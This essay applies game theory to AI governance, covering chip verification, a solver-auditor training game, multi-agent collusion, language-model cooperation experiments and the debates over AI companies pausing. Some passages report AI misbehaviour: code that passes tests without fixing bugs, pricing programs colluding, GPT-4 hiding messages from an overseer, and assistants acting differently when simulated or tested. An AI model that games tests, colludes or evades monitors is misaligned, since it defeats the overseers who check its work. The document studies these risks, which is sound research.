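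All of this depends on rival governments being able to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest an open or jointly developed design, inspectors in the factories, and detailed tests on a random sample of finished devices. If testers examined one device in a thousand and always recognised a compromised one, a state that tried to slip 1,000 compromised devices through would have a 63 per cent chance of being caught. With about 380 devices, the chance would be 32 per cent, which is enough for deterrence in Gan's example. However, sampling would not detect a state that trained its models on chips without the secure processor, and a state might stockpile such chips beforehand or manufacture them in secret. Aarne and Petrie therefore also propose tracking the chip supply chain and relying on national intelligence agencies to look for hidden data centres.

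## AI systems as players

Every player so far has been a person or an organisation run by people. But AI systems set prices, negotiate for their users and write code that other systems check, and a modeller can draw up payoff tables for them too. Choosing the numbers is hard because a company's payoffs stand for what the people running it want, but it is less clear what a language model's payoffs should stand for.

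### What a trained system's payoff could mean

A modeller can base an AI system's payoffs on its training reward, which is the score that developers give its outputs while they adjust its weights, or on the interest of whoever deploys it. The modeller can also observe what the system chooses and work out which payoffs would make those choices best responses.

These answers can differ. Suppose a model can either fix a bug or write code that passes the tests without fixing it. If the developer rewards it for passing the tests, both actions have a payoff of 1. A customer who deploys the model might value the fix at 1 and the code that only passes the tests at −1. If the model nearly always fixes the bug, its behaviour suggests that it prefers to do so, even though both actions earn the same reward.

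Agarwal and colleagues define a model's incentives by its training reward, without claiming anything about what the model wants. A system is "incentivized" towards a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour locally more probable. On this reading, a penalty affects a model only during training, so a new penalty has no effect on a finished model unless developers retrain it or someone mentions the penalty in a prompt.

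In most experiments with language models, the experimenter instead writes the payoffs into the prompt, often with an instruction to maximise them. The payoffs then belong to an imagined user, and the experiment measures how well the model pursues them. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) looks for recognisable strategies in models' moves over repeated games, but warns that such behaviour does not reflect genuine intentions or internal goals.

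### The solver and the auditor

Agarwal and colleagues adapt the inspection game to train models. A solver gives an answer to a question that is either aligned (what the user wanted) or misaligned (for example, persuasive but wrong). An auditor then decides whether to send the answer for a thorough check. In the simplest version, the check is always accurate.

The solver receives a reward r_A if the auditor finds its answer aligned or does not check it. If the auditor finds the answer misaligned, the solver receives a lower amount r_M, which can be negative. A misaligned answer always earns the solver an additional Ω, which represents a side effect of ordinary training that can favour a plausible guess over an admission of ignorance. The auditor gains r_catch for catching a misaligned answer, loses r_audit on every audit, and loses a further r_fp if the audited answer turns out to be aligned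 (a false positive).

Let q be the probability of an audit. A misaligned answer gains the solver Ω for certain and costs it r_A − r_M with probability q, so the solver is indifferent when

q = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

Let a be the probability that the answer is aligned. An audit yields (1 − a) × r_catch − a × r_fp − r_audit on average, and no audit yields 0. The auditor is indifferent when

a = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp).

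Suppose, with invented values, that r_A = 1, r_M = −1 and Ω = 0.5 for the solver, and r_catch = 4, r_audit = 1 and r_fp = 1 for the auditor. In equilibrium, the auditor checks 25 per cent of answers and 60 per cent of answers are aligned. In the next table, one value changes at a time.

| Change | Aligned answers | Audits | Misaligned answers that escape an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 25% | 30% |
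| Solver's payoff when caught falls from −1 to −4 | 60% | 10% | 36% |
| Solver's gain Ω rises from 0.5 to 1 | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Catch reward rises from 4 to 9 | 80% | 25% | 15% |
| Audit cost falls from 1 to 0.5 | 70% | 25% | 23% |
| False-positive cost falls from 1 to 0 | 75% | 25% | 19% |

The second row shows the paradox of penalties again. In the last row, penalizing the auditor for false alarms makes it less willing to check, and the solver then gives more misaligned answers. This makes the rewards harder to design, because such a penalty seems sensible.

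### Why the rewards change during training

The user's preferred outcome is aligned answers without the expense of audits, but this isn't an equilibrium because a solver that faces no audits gains Ω by misaligning.

The mixed equilibrium may not last either. In the example, training gradually pushes the solver towards alignment while the audit rate is above 25 per cent, and pushes the auditor towards fewer audits once more than 60 per cent of answers are aligned. The audit and alignment rates can keep circling the equilibrium without settling there. Agarwal and colleagues note that the equilibrium is not in general stable, and that there may be no setting of the models' weights that produces it.

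They therefore change the rewards during training to keep the two models near the outcome the user wants. A controller picks one of eight sets of rewards, and both models train under it for a while. The controller then scores the results by the user's values and favours sets that have scored well, while still trying those with few results so far. A correct answer that the auditor does not flag scores 1, a wrong answer that it flags scores 0.5, and a refusal to answer scores 0.1. A correct answer that the auditor flags scores −0.3, and a wrong answer that it does not flag scores −1.

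To test this, Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver and an auditor from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a fairly small open model. The solver either writes a program or declines. The auditor reads the program, then either declines or writes a test that should fail if the program has a bug. They count a program that fails the benchmark's own tests as a hallucination. The table gives hallucinations as a share of all attempts and refusals on tasks held back from training.

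| Training method | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |
| Both trained, fixed reward for correctness | 60.8% |
| Both trained, fixed detailed rewards | 59.8% |
| Both trained, changing rewards | 28.6% |

The fall from 59.8 to 28.6 per cent is the 52 per cent reduction they report. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of 400 programming tasks, the rate was 84 per cent with the fixed reward for correctness and 56.75 per cent with changing rewards, a reduction of 32 per cent.

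Much of the improvement on LiveCodeBench came from declining to answer. The solver trained with changing rewards solved fewer tasks overall than the one trained with a fixed reward, which solved at most 16 per cent. The solver trained with changing rewards must therefore have left more than a quarter of the tasks without a complete answer. When it did answer, it was right more often than the others.

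It also scored lower on the user's values than the untrained model. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the refusals. Under their scoring, a wrong answer that the auditor flags scores higher than a refusal, so a solver that guesses in front of a good auditor can outscore one that admits it doesn't know.

The experiment includes only one run of each training method. The results also don't show that fixed rewards fail because the models keep cycling in response to each other, since hallucination rates under fixed rewards stayed near their starting level. The experiment is better evidence for changing the rewards than for the game-theoretic explanation of why that helps.

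### When systems with different owners meet

A single designer sets the rewards of both the solver and the auditor. But AI systems that interact on roads or in markets often have different owners, so nobody controls both sides. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* sorts the resulting failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination is a failure between agents that rank all outcomes identically. Two self-driving cars making way for an ambulance have nearly identical rankings. Agents competing for the same prize rank the outcomes differently, because each wants to win it.

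| | B pulls left | B pulls right |
|---|---|---|
| **A pulls left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A pulls right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching cells are equilibria, and the payoffs don't favour either one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* includes an experiment that trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling right and another on the Indian rule of pulling left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Two drivers who each tossed a coin would fail only half the time in this table. Training can therefore make two systems less reliable together even when it makes each one more reliable alone.

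Conflict is any outcome that agents with partly different goals could have made better for one of them without making it worse for the others. For example, an AI assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town and let its user decide later. If every assistant did this, nobody could find a table.

| | B books one table | B books every table |
|---|---|---|
| **A books one table** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
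| **A books every table** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs from *CoopEval*, a benchmark by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026). A player who cooperates gives up 1, and the other player gains 2. Shared resources create similar problems for larger groups. In GovSim, a 2024 test, groups of language models fished a lake, grazed a pasture or ran polluting factories. The best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of runs.

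Collusion is cooperation that people outside the game don't want. In the table below, two pricing programs have the same payoffs as the two assistants, and the third number is an invented payoff for their customers.

| | B keeps its price high | B cuts its price |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its price high** | 2, 2, 0 | 0, 3, 3 |
| **A cuts its price** | 3, 0, 3 | 1, 1, 4 |

Mutual cooperation solves the assistants' problem, but between pricing programs it gives the lowest combined payoff for the three parties. In a single round, each program would cut its price. But pricing programs compete every day, and can learn that high prices are profitable if the other side matches them. German petrol stations began to adopt such programs in 2017, and adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two stations. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats this as strong evidence of collusion,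 although the programs could have colluded without anyone instructing them to.

A solver and an auditor could also collude, if the auditor learned to overlook the solver's mistakes. They might not need an open channel. In a 2024 experiment described in the same report, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model without being detected by an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time.

Miscoordination should become rarer as systems get better at communicating and predicting one another. Greater ability is less likely to prevent conflict and collusion, because these failures come from the agents' goals, which more capable systems may be better at achieving.

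### What language models choose

Cobben and colleagues gave their 1,535 safety scenarios to 15 language models. In one scenario, a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. The scenario has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but describes them in words. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment.

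Each model played both sides of every scenario. Across all six types of game, the models missed the outcome with the highest total payoff 39 per cent of the time. The table shows how often some of them reached it. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 84% |
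| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 79% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 57% |

Most models did well in chicken, which fits the payoffs, since mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. The models differed sharply in the prisoner's dilemma, and the results don't fit a simple scale from selfish to cooperative. A player that maximized the payoffs in the scenario would never cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma but might in a stag hunt. GPT-5.2 cooperated more often in the dilemmas (59 per cent) than in the stag hunts (31 per cent). It also had trouble finding the better equilibrium when Tewolde and colleagues gave it a stag hunt without a safety scenario.

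How often models cooperate depends heavily on their instructions. In *CoopEval*, the prompt states the payoffs and tells each model to maximize its own points. Given this prompt, all the recent models defected almost every time in one-round dilemmas. These included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had cooperated in 59 and 75 per cent of Cobben and colleagues' dilemmas, respectively. Only the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

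Cobben and colleagues found a similar change within their scenarios. When they added numerical payoffs to the stories, models reached the best total payoff about 11 percentage points less often in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. When they removed the stories and left only the numbers, models chose the equilibrium action in 91 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas. It is therefore unsafe to infer a model's payoffs from its behaviour in one setting, because its choices can change with the wording.

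A test can also mislead if the model recognises it as a test. Cobben and colleagues had another model search the reasoning of ten models for signs of such recognition, and it found them in 0.34 per cent of cases. The low rate is reassuring, but a model's written reasoning may omit some of what affects its choice.

A model that follows the *CoopEval* instructions should defect in a single round, so Tewolde and colleagues also changed the game. In one version, the same two players have an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round, so they play five rounds on average. With the payoffs in the table above, two players who cooperate until somebody defects can expect 10 points each. A player who defects in the first round can expect only 3 + 4 × 1 = 7, so cooperating earns more points. The next table shows the models' average payoffs across four kinds of dilemma, on a scale from 0 (everyone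 defects) to 100 (everyone cooperates).

| Change to the game | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| New partners each round, with records of past play | 23–32 |
| Same partner each round | 59 |
| A mediator that can act for those who delegate to it | 70 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, full records, mediators and contracts can each support complete cooperation in equilibrium. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't predict which of the changes will work best with real models. When they simulated users switching to the models that earned most, the scores for repeated play, mediators and contracts rose to at least 99. In the unchanged game, the same switching drove out the cooperative models.

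Whether a remedy helps depends on the game. In Cobben and colleagues' chicken scenarios, adding messages between the players raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6 to 26 per cent, and adding contracts raised it to 38 per cent. Models that predicted the other side would swerve often drove straight on.

Earlier models behaved differently. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 100-round prisoner's dilemmas in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as a typical person. A modeller who assumed from these results that later models would behave the same way would have been wrong within a few years.

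### Simulating the other player

Someone with access to an AI system can run a copy to see what it does, which no one can do with a company or a state. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, treat running the copy as an extra action in the payoff table.

Their example is a trust game in which Alice has $100,000 and can let a company's AI assistant invest it. If the assistant cooperates, she and the company make $25,000 each. If the company has instructed it to defect, the company takes her money and the profit, $150,000 in total. Alice can also walk out, or pay $7,000 to run the assistant in a sandbox and trust it only if it cooperates there. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

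| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, Alice walks out in every equilibrium. With it, there is a second kind of equilibrium, in which she sometimes trusts the assistant and sometimes simulates it. If the assistant defects with probability d, trusting yields Alice 25 − 125d and simulating yields 18 − 25d, so she is indifferent when d is 7 per cent. The company earns 25 from a cooperative assistant and 150 from a defecting one, but the 150 only if Alice trusts it blindly. The company is therefore indifferent when she trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

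As in the inspection game, each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs. The defection rate is the cost of a simulation divided by the $100,000 it can save, so halving the cost halves the rate to 3.5 per cent but doesn't change how often Alice simulates. Above a cost of $20,000, simulation isn't worth paying for and the new equilibrium disappears, while the old one remains whatever the cost. If Alice thinks defection is more than 72 per cent likely, she walks out without simulating.

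The result assumes that the assistant can't tell a simulation from a real interaction, or can't act on the difference. If the assistant cooperated only in simulation, the simulation wouldn't predict its real behaviour.

It also assumes that the simulation shows exactly what the assistant will do. An assistant could choose at random, in a way that Alice can't reproduce. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that simulation is useless in the basic trust game if it reveals only how likely the assistant is to cooperate. With the payoffs above, Alice would still be willing to trust an assistant that cooperates 80 per cent of the time, although her average gain would be zero. The company therefore has no reason to offer one that cooperates more often, and Alice would never recover the cost of the simulation.

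The benefit returns if Alice can trust the assistant partially. In their version, which has slightly different payoffs, partial trust halves the profit and cuts the possible loss to a quarter. Alice trusts the assistant fully only if it cooperates at least 88 per cent of the time. A less reliable assistant would get only partial trust, so the company has a reason to meet that threshold. Alice and the company then both gain, provided that simulation is cheap.

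Simulation can also hurt the player who uses it, as in this game from the 2023 paper.

| | B plays left | B plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is dominant for B, so without simulation A plays down and gets 2. If B knows that A will always simulate it, B can commit to playing right, because A will see that move before choosing its own. A then does best to play up and gets only 1, while B's payoff rises from 1 to 2. In other games, where cooperation depends on the simulated player keeping something private, simulation harms both players.

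### Whether copies are one player or many

Trained systems are easy to copy, so a single model may have millions of instances running. One way to count the players among them is by their payoffs. Two copies that pursue the same goal for one user share every payoff, so their interests don't conflict, though they can still fail to coordinate. Two copies that negotiate for a buyer and a seller are two players, even if their weights are identical. The solver and auditor in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment came from the same model, but separate rewards made them opponents.

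Knowing the payoffs isn't enough to predict how AI systems will act, because a Nash equilibrium also assumes that players choose independently. If A and B are exact copies with the same input and no randomness, they always choose the same action, so neither can deviate alone. In the prisoner's dilemma above, they can only both cooperate and get 2 each or both defect and get 1 each, so cooperating looks better.

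Evidential decision theorists accept this argument because A's choice is good evidence of B's, but causal decision theorists reject it because A's choice doesn't cause B's, so defection is still dominant.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, describe a range of cases between independent players and exact copies. Let b be the probability that the other player makes the same change as A. In their equilibrium concept, mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is stable when R ≥ bP + (1 − b)T, or

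b ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

For payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, this is one half. Gan's condition for the chance of exposing a secret AI programme has the same form, because b and the chance of exposure both give the probability that a defector ends up facing another defector. At b = 0 the solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 the copies choose whatever is best for all of them when they act alike.

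Exact copies are rare, because two agents qualify only if they have the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. Agents acting for a buyer and a seller, for example, have different prompts. Similarity also matters less in large groups. If one player changes its choice and each of nine others independently has a 90 per cent chance of following, the chance that all nine follow is only about 39 per cent.

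Kundu and colleagues told nine language models how similar they were to the other player in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six of the models always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, switching fully somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often on causal grounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a similarity of 80 per cent, where it did so 70 per cent of the time, but it never cooperated at higher levels. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout. Each model gave only ten answers at each level, so small differences mean little, but the models clearly differ.

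The models' cooperation hardly depended on how the experimenters had measured similarity, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. An agent could therefore exploit such models by claiming to resemble them and then defecting.

Even genuine similarity doesn't always help. Suppose two copies must divide two tasks between them without communicating, and succeed only if they choose different ones. They always fail if they always make the same choice. The best they can do with the same strategy is to each toss their own coin, which succeeds half the time. An ordinary pair of players could settle on a convention that gives each its own task.

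Copies also change what an inspector can learn. In the earlier example, five developers each had an independent 25 per cent chance of violating a rule, and a perfect inspection of all five found nothing 24 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that five companies use copies of one model, which has a 25 per cent chance of a hidden fault. A perfect inspection of all five would find nothing 75 per cent of the time, and would otherwise find the fault in all five. Inspecting one copy would reveal as much as inspecting all of them, but a fault the inspector missed would be present in every copy.

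## Order of moves, promises and hidden information

The payoff tables for races assume that developers choose at the same time. In practice, a company can announce a pause and wait to see what its rivals do. Whether that helps depends on which game the companies are playing.

### Moving first

In the stag hunt from the two-developer example, each developer gets 5 if both pause (R), 4 for racing alone (T), 2 if both race (P) and 1 for pausing alone (S). With simultaneous moves, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria. Suppose instead that A moves first and B sees A's choice before moving. If A pauses, B gets 5 by pausing and 4 by racing, so B pauses. If A races, B gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing, so B races. A therefore gets 5 by pausing and 2 by racing, so it pauses. The payoffs are the same as before, but mutual racing is no longer a sensible outcome.

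The same reasoning gives other results in the prisoner's dilemma and the game of chicken from that example.

| Game | T, R, P, S | B's reply to a pause | B's reply to a race | A's payoff from pausing | A's payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4, 5, 2, 1 | Pauses | Races | 5 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7.2, 5, 4, 1.8 | Races | Races | 1.8 | 4 |
| Chicken | 6.4, 5, 1.5, 1.6 | Races | Pauses | 1.6 | 6.4 |

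In the prisoner's dilemma, developer B races whatever developer A does, so A gains nothing by going first. In chicken, the first mover races and the other gives way, so a visible first move rewards the less cautious developer.

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that even if every company thinks a slowdown would make AI safer, none wants to slow down first, because its rivals would then win customers, investors and researchers. Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* makes the same point. Both describe the second row of the table. If the companies were in the first row, company A could start a general pause by pausing first, provided that the others could see the pause and that A couldn't secretly resume. If company B suspects that A is still training a model in secret, the two are back in the simultaneous game.

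A binding promise by the second mover can lead both players to pause in the prisoner's dilemma. If B is bound to match whatever A does, A gets 5 by pausing and 4 by racing, so both pause. B also gains from being bound, since it gets 5 instead of 4. But once A has paused, B could gain 2.2 by breaking its promise, so B has reason to keep it only if breaking it would also bring a loss greater than 2.2.

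### Threats that nobody would carry out

When B sees A's choice before choosing, the table needs a column for each of B's four complete plans. In the stag hunt, these plans give the following payoffs, with A's payoff listed first.

| | B always pauses | B always races | B copies A | B does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 5, 5 | 1, 4 | 5, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

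Three cells are Nash equilibria. In two of them, A pauses and B plans either to pause always or to copy A. In the third, B plans always to race, and A races because it expects this. But if A did pause, B would get 4 by racing as planned and 5 by pausing. The third cell is an equilibrium only because A never pauses, so B never has to carry out that part of its plan.

Game theorists exclude such cases by working backwards from the last move, as Laufer and colleagues do in their supply chain model. A combination of plans is called a subgame-perfect equilibrium if each plan remains a best response to the others after every possible earlier move. The only such equilibrium here is the one in which A pauses and B copies. Anyone who draws a policy conclusion from a table of plans should therefore check whether it depends on a threat or promise that the player who made it would not want to carry out.

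### When the regulator leads

Threats of this kind are common in regulation. Suppose a company can finish its tests or release early, and a regulator can plan to restrict an early release or to allow it. A restriction would take a popular service away from its users, and the regulator would get the blame. The payoffs below are invented, and the company's are listed first.

| | Regulator would restrict | Regulator would allow |
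|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Company releases early** | −2, −3 | 4, −1 |

The game has two equilibria. In one, the company tests because it expects the regulator to restrict an early release. In the other, the company releases early and the regulator allows it. Only the second survives backward induction, because once the company has released early, the regulator loses 1 by allowing the release and 3 by restricting it. The company can therefore release early and get 4.

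The outcome changes if the regulator can bind itself first, for instance with a law that makes the restriction automatic. The company then gets 2 if it finishes its tests and −2 if it doesn't, so it finishes them. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm sets its output before another. The leader commits to an action, and the follower sees the commitment and chooses its best response. One example is von Stengel's inspector leadership, in which an agency announces its inspection rate in advance.

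*A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (2023) models regulation as a Stackelberg game between agencies and AI companies, and argues that this captures the relationship better than simultaneous moves. Either side can lead. The paper matches one version to civil uses of AI and the other to safety-critical and military uses, and suggests that the choice of leader could also depend on how capable the systems are. In the example above, leading raises the regulator's payoff from −1 to 2 and the company's from 2 to 4, so both have reason to move first. A company that releases models every few months will often move before a legislature does.

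A regulator that can't bind itself may do better by threatening a milder penalty, if the company would expect it to impose that penalty but not a ban. Suppose the regulator could suspend new sign-ups without affecting existing users, which would leave the company with a payoff of 1 and the regulator with a loss of 0.5. The regulator would impose the suspension, because it would lose 1 by allowing the release. The company would then finish its tests, because that gives it a payoff of 2.

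### What AI companies have promised

Companies' promises to pause differ mainly in what they depend on. An unconditional promise is hard to believe in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company gets a payoff of 1.8 if it pauses alone and at least 4 if it races. Anthropic used to make roughly this kind of promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its AI development to safeguards. It had pledged to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

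A company with a large lead loses little by pausing alone, so the new promise is easier to believe than the old one. But it covers fewer situations and leaves out close races, where companies have the strongest incentive to cut corners.

According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. This resembles the plan of copying A in the table above, which sustains mutual restraint in a stag hunt. A company has less to gain from cutting corners if it knows a rival will do the same. But if several companies have the same clause, one careless release could loosen the safeguards of all of them.

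In March 2026, a group called StopTheRace.ai organised a protest to demand that AI companies promise to stop AI research if every other AI company in the world agreed to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally agreed to something like this in principle. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new policy stopped short of an explicit commitment.

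In the prisoner's dilemma, signing such a promise never makes a company worse off. Each company gets 5 if all of them sign and keep the promise, and 4 if anyone refuses, because the race then goes on as before. A signature therefore reveals almost nothing about how a company would behave. Marcus made this objection in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development* in June 2026, calling Anthropic's talk of a possible pause a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" timed for its stock market listing. A promise that needs unanimity can also easily fail to take effect. If six companies each sign with a probability of 80 per cent, independently of one another, all six sign only 26 per cent of the time. Such a promise can still be useful if its condition is met and someone can enforce it. In simulations by Han and colleagues, commitments that also take effect only if both sides offer them reduced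 unsafe play.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the letter and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatories describe each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, so endorsing the letter didn't commit either company to any significant sacrifice.

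### Pacing the frontier

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September 2026 with an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* summarises its three steps as independent safety reviewers inside the companies, shared safety standards within democratic countries, and eventually global agreements. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China.

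Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman pledged that OpenAI, its closest rival, would match it, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). The first row of the opening table predicts this sequence. However, a company gives up much less by taking this step than by pausing, so it might match a rival's reviewers and still race ahead if that rival stopped training new models.

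A second essay, published on 30 November, announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". The company also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make future models more capable, and it asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

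Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides when the work that justifies the delay is finished and which research counts as safety work exempt from the 14-day rule. A rival can't respond to a first move it can't observe, so a pause of this kind does little to bring about a general pause.

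The post does accept that something was moved, because the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so it is better evidence than an essay. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors.

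### Whether to pause alone

In October 2026, *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) criticised the view that a company convinced of the danger must stop before anyone else does. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses "SURA" (stop unilaterally and raise awareness) for the position that concerned companies, employees and countries should stop even if the race continues without them, with no plan for what happens then.

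Alexander contrasts SURA with two other strategies. Plan A is a global pause, which he hopes would last decades. If no such agreement can be reached, Plan C is for the leading companies that take the danger seriously to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company allows. They spend that time on safety research with systems on the verge of superintelligence, then release just before less careful rivals catch up. A company that stops early loses the lead that Plan C needs. Alexander objects that SURA gives up much of the chance of carrying out Plan C for at most a tiny increase in the chance of Plan A.

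Geoffrey Irving (2026), an AI safety researcher, replied three days later in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacks a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a company stops its frontier training runs and moves the staff to safety research and products. It resumes training if the pause doesn't lead others to pause. The company defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors.

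In the prisoner's dilemma, A needs much less confidence that B will join a pause if A can resume racing. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over the race, and A pauses at the start. If B is still racing after a tenth of the race, A resumes and gets 0.1 × 1.8 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.78, which is 0.22 less than if it had never paused. If B joins at once and the pause holds, A gets 5. Pausing is therefore worthwhile if A thinks B is more than 18 per cent likely to join. If A could never end the pause, the threshold would be 69 per cent.

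The time limit also gives B a reason to join. Against an open-ended pause, B gets 7.2 by racing and 5 by joining. If A will resume after a fraction t of the race, racing gives B

7.2t + 4(1 − t),

which is less than 5 as long as t is below about 31 per cent. A short trial can therefore succeed where a permanent pause would only hand B the lead. Each company must also notice later breaches just as quickly, and near the end of the race there is no time left to punish one.

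These figures assume that A can make up for the pause by resuming. If a small lead decides the race, a tenth of the race may be too much to give up. Alexander's point about timing applies here too, because a company with a six-month lead that spends two months on a failed trial has at most four left for Plan C. He and Irving disagree partly about how likely rivals are to follow and partly about how much more a month of safety research is worth at the end of the race than at the beginning.

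Irving doubts that a conditional pause is easier to ask for than an immediate one, although campaigners often treat it that way because it commits a company to so little. A company that makes a conditional promise must later act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, and companies rarely act on evidence like that. Deciding to stop now doesn't require that judgement. Under Irving's own plan, the company still has to judge whether the others have followed, but only after it has paused, so ambiguous evidence doesn't keep the pause from starting.

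In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the same blogger, thezvi, agrees that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of the hope of success rests on Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. He accepts that the world as a whole should prepare for both outcomes, but expects modest unilateral steps, such as employees resigning and raising the alarm, to help Plan A and perhaps Plan C as well. He also rejects the argument that someone else will build the technology anyway. For a person who thinks it wrong to build something that might kill everyone, racing has a low payoff whatever the rival does, so the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

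The more likely the fallback, Plan C, is to work, the less a company should risk for a general pause. In an exchange that the post reproduces, Alexander gives a very good version of Plan C a better than 90 per cent chance of working, while Oliver Habryka finds it wild to think that one side could solve the problem with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

### Pausing first as a country

Governments face the same choice. In his second essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues instead that the United States should pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined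 to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Irving proposes the same plan for companies.

The harm from a failed attempt depends on whether the follower keeps its speed when the leader slows down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American developers closely. They learn from the outputs of American models, use methods that others have shown to work, and pick up leaked ideas, so they have less to copy when American developers release less.

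The article concludes that limits on computing power or on automated research would take away a sizeable part of the United States' lead but probably not all of it, and that longer delays before release would leave the real gap about the same. In the payoff table, this means a higher S for the leader and a lower T for the follower. If S rose from 1.8 to more than 4, the leader would do better to pause even while its rival raced. The argument doesn't apply to a developer in last place, because it has no rival behind it to slow down.

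### Safety pause or cartel

An agreement among leading companies to slow down closely resembles an agreement to restrict output. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* asks whether US antitrust law, which forbids collusion between competitors, might prevent this. It also suggests that the proposals may be meant to pre-empt government regulation, and objects to an oversight body run by the companies it oversees.

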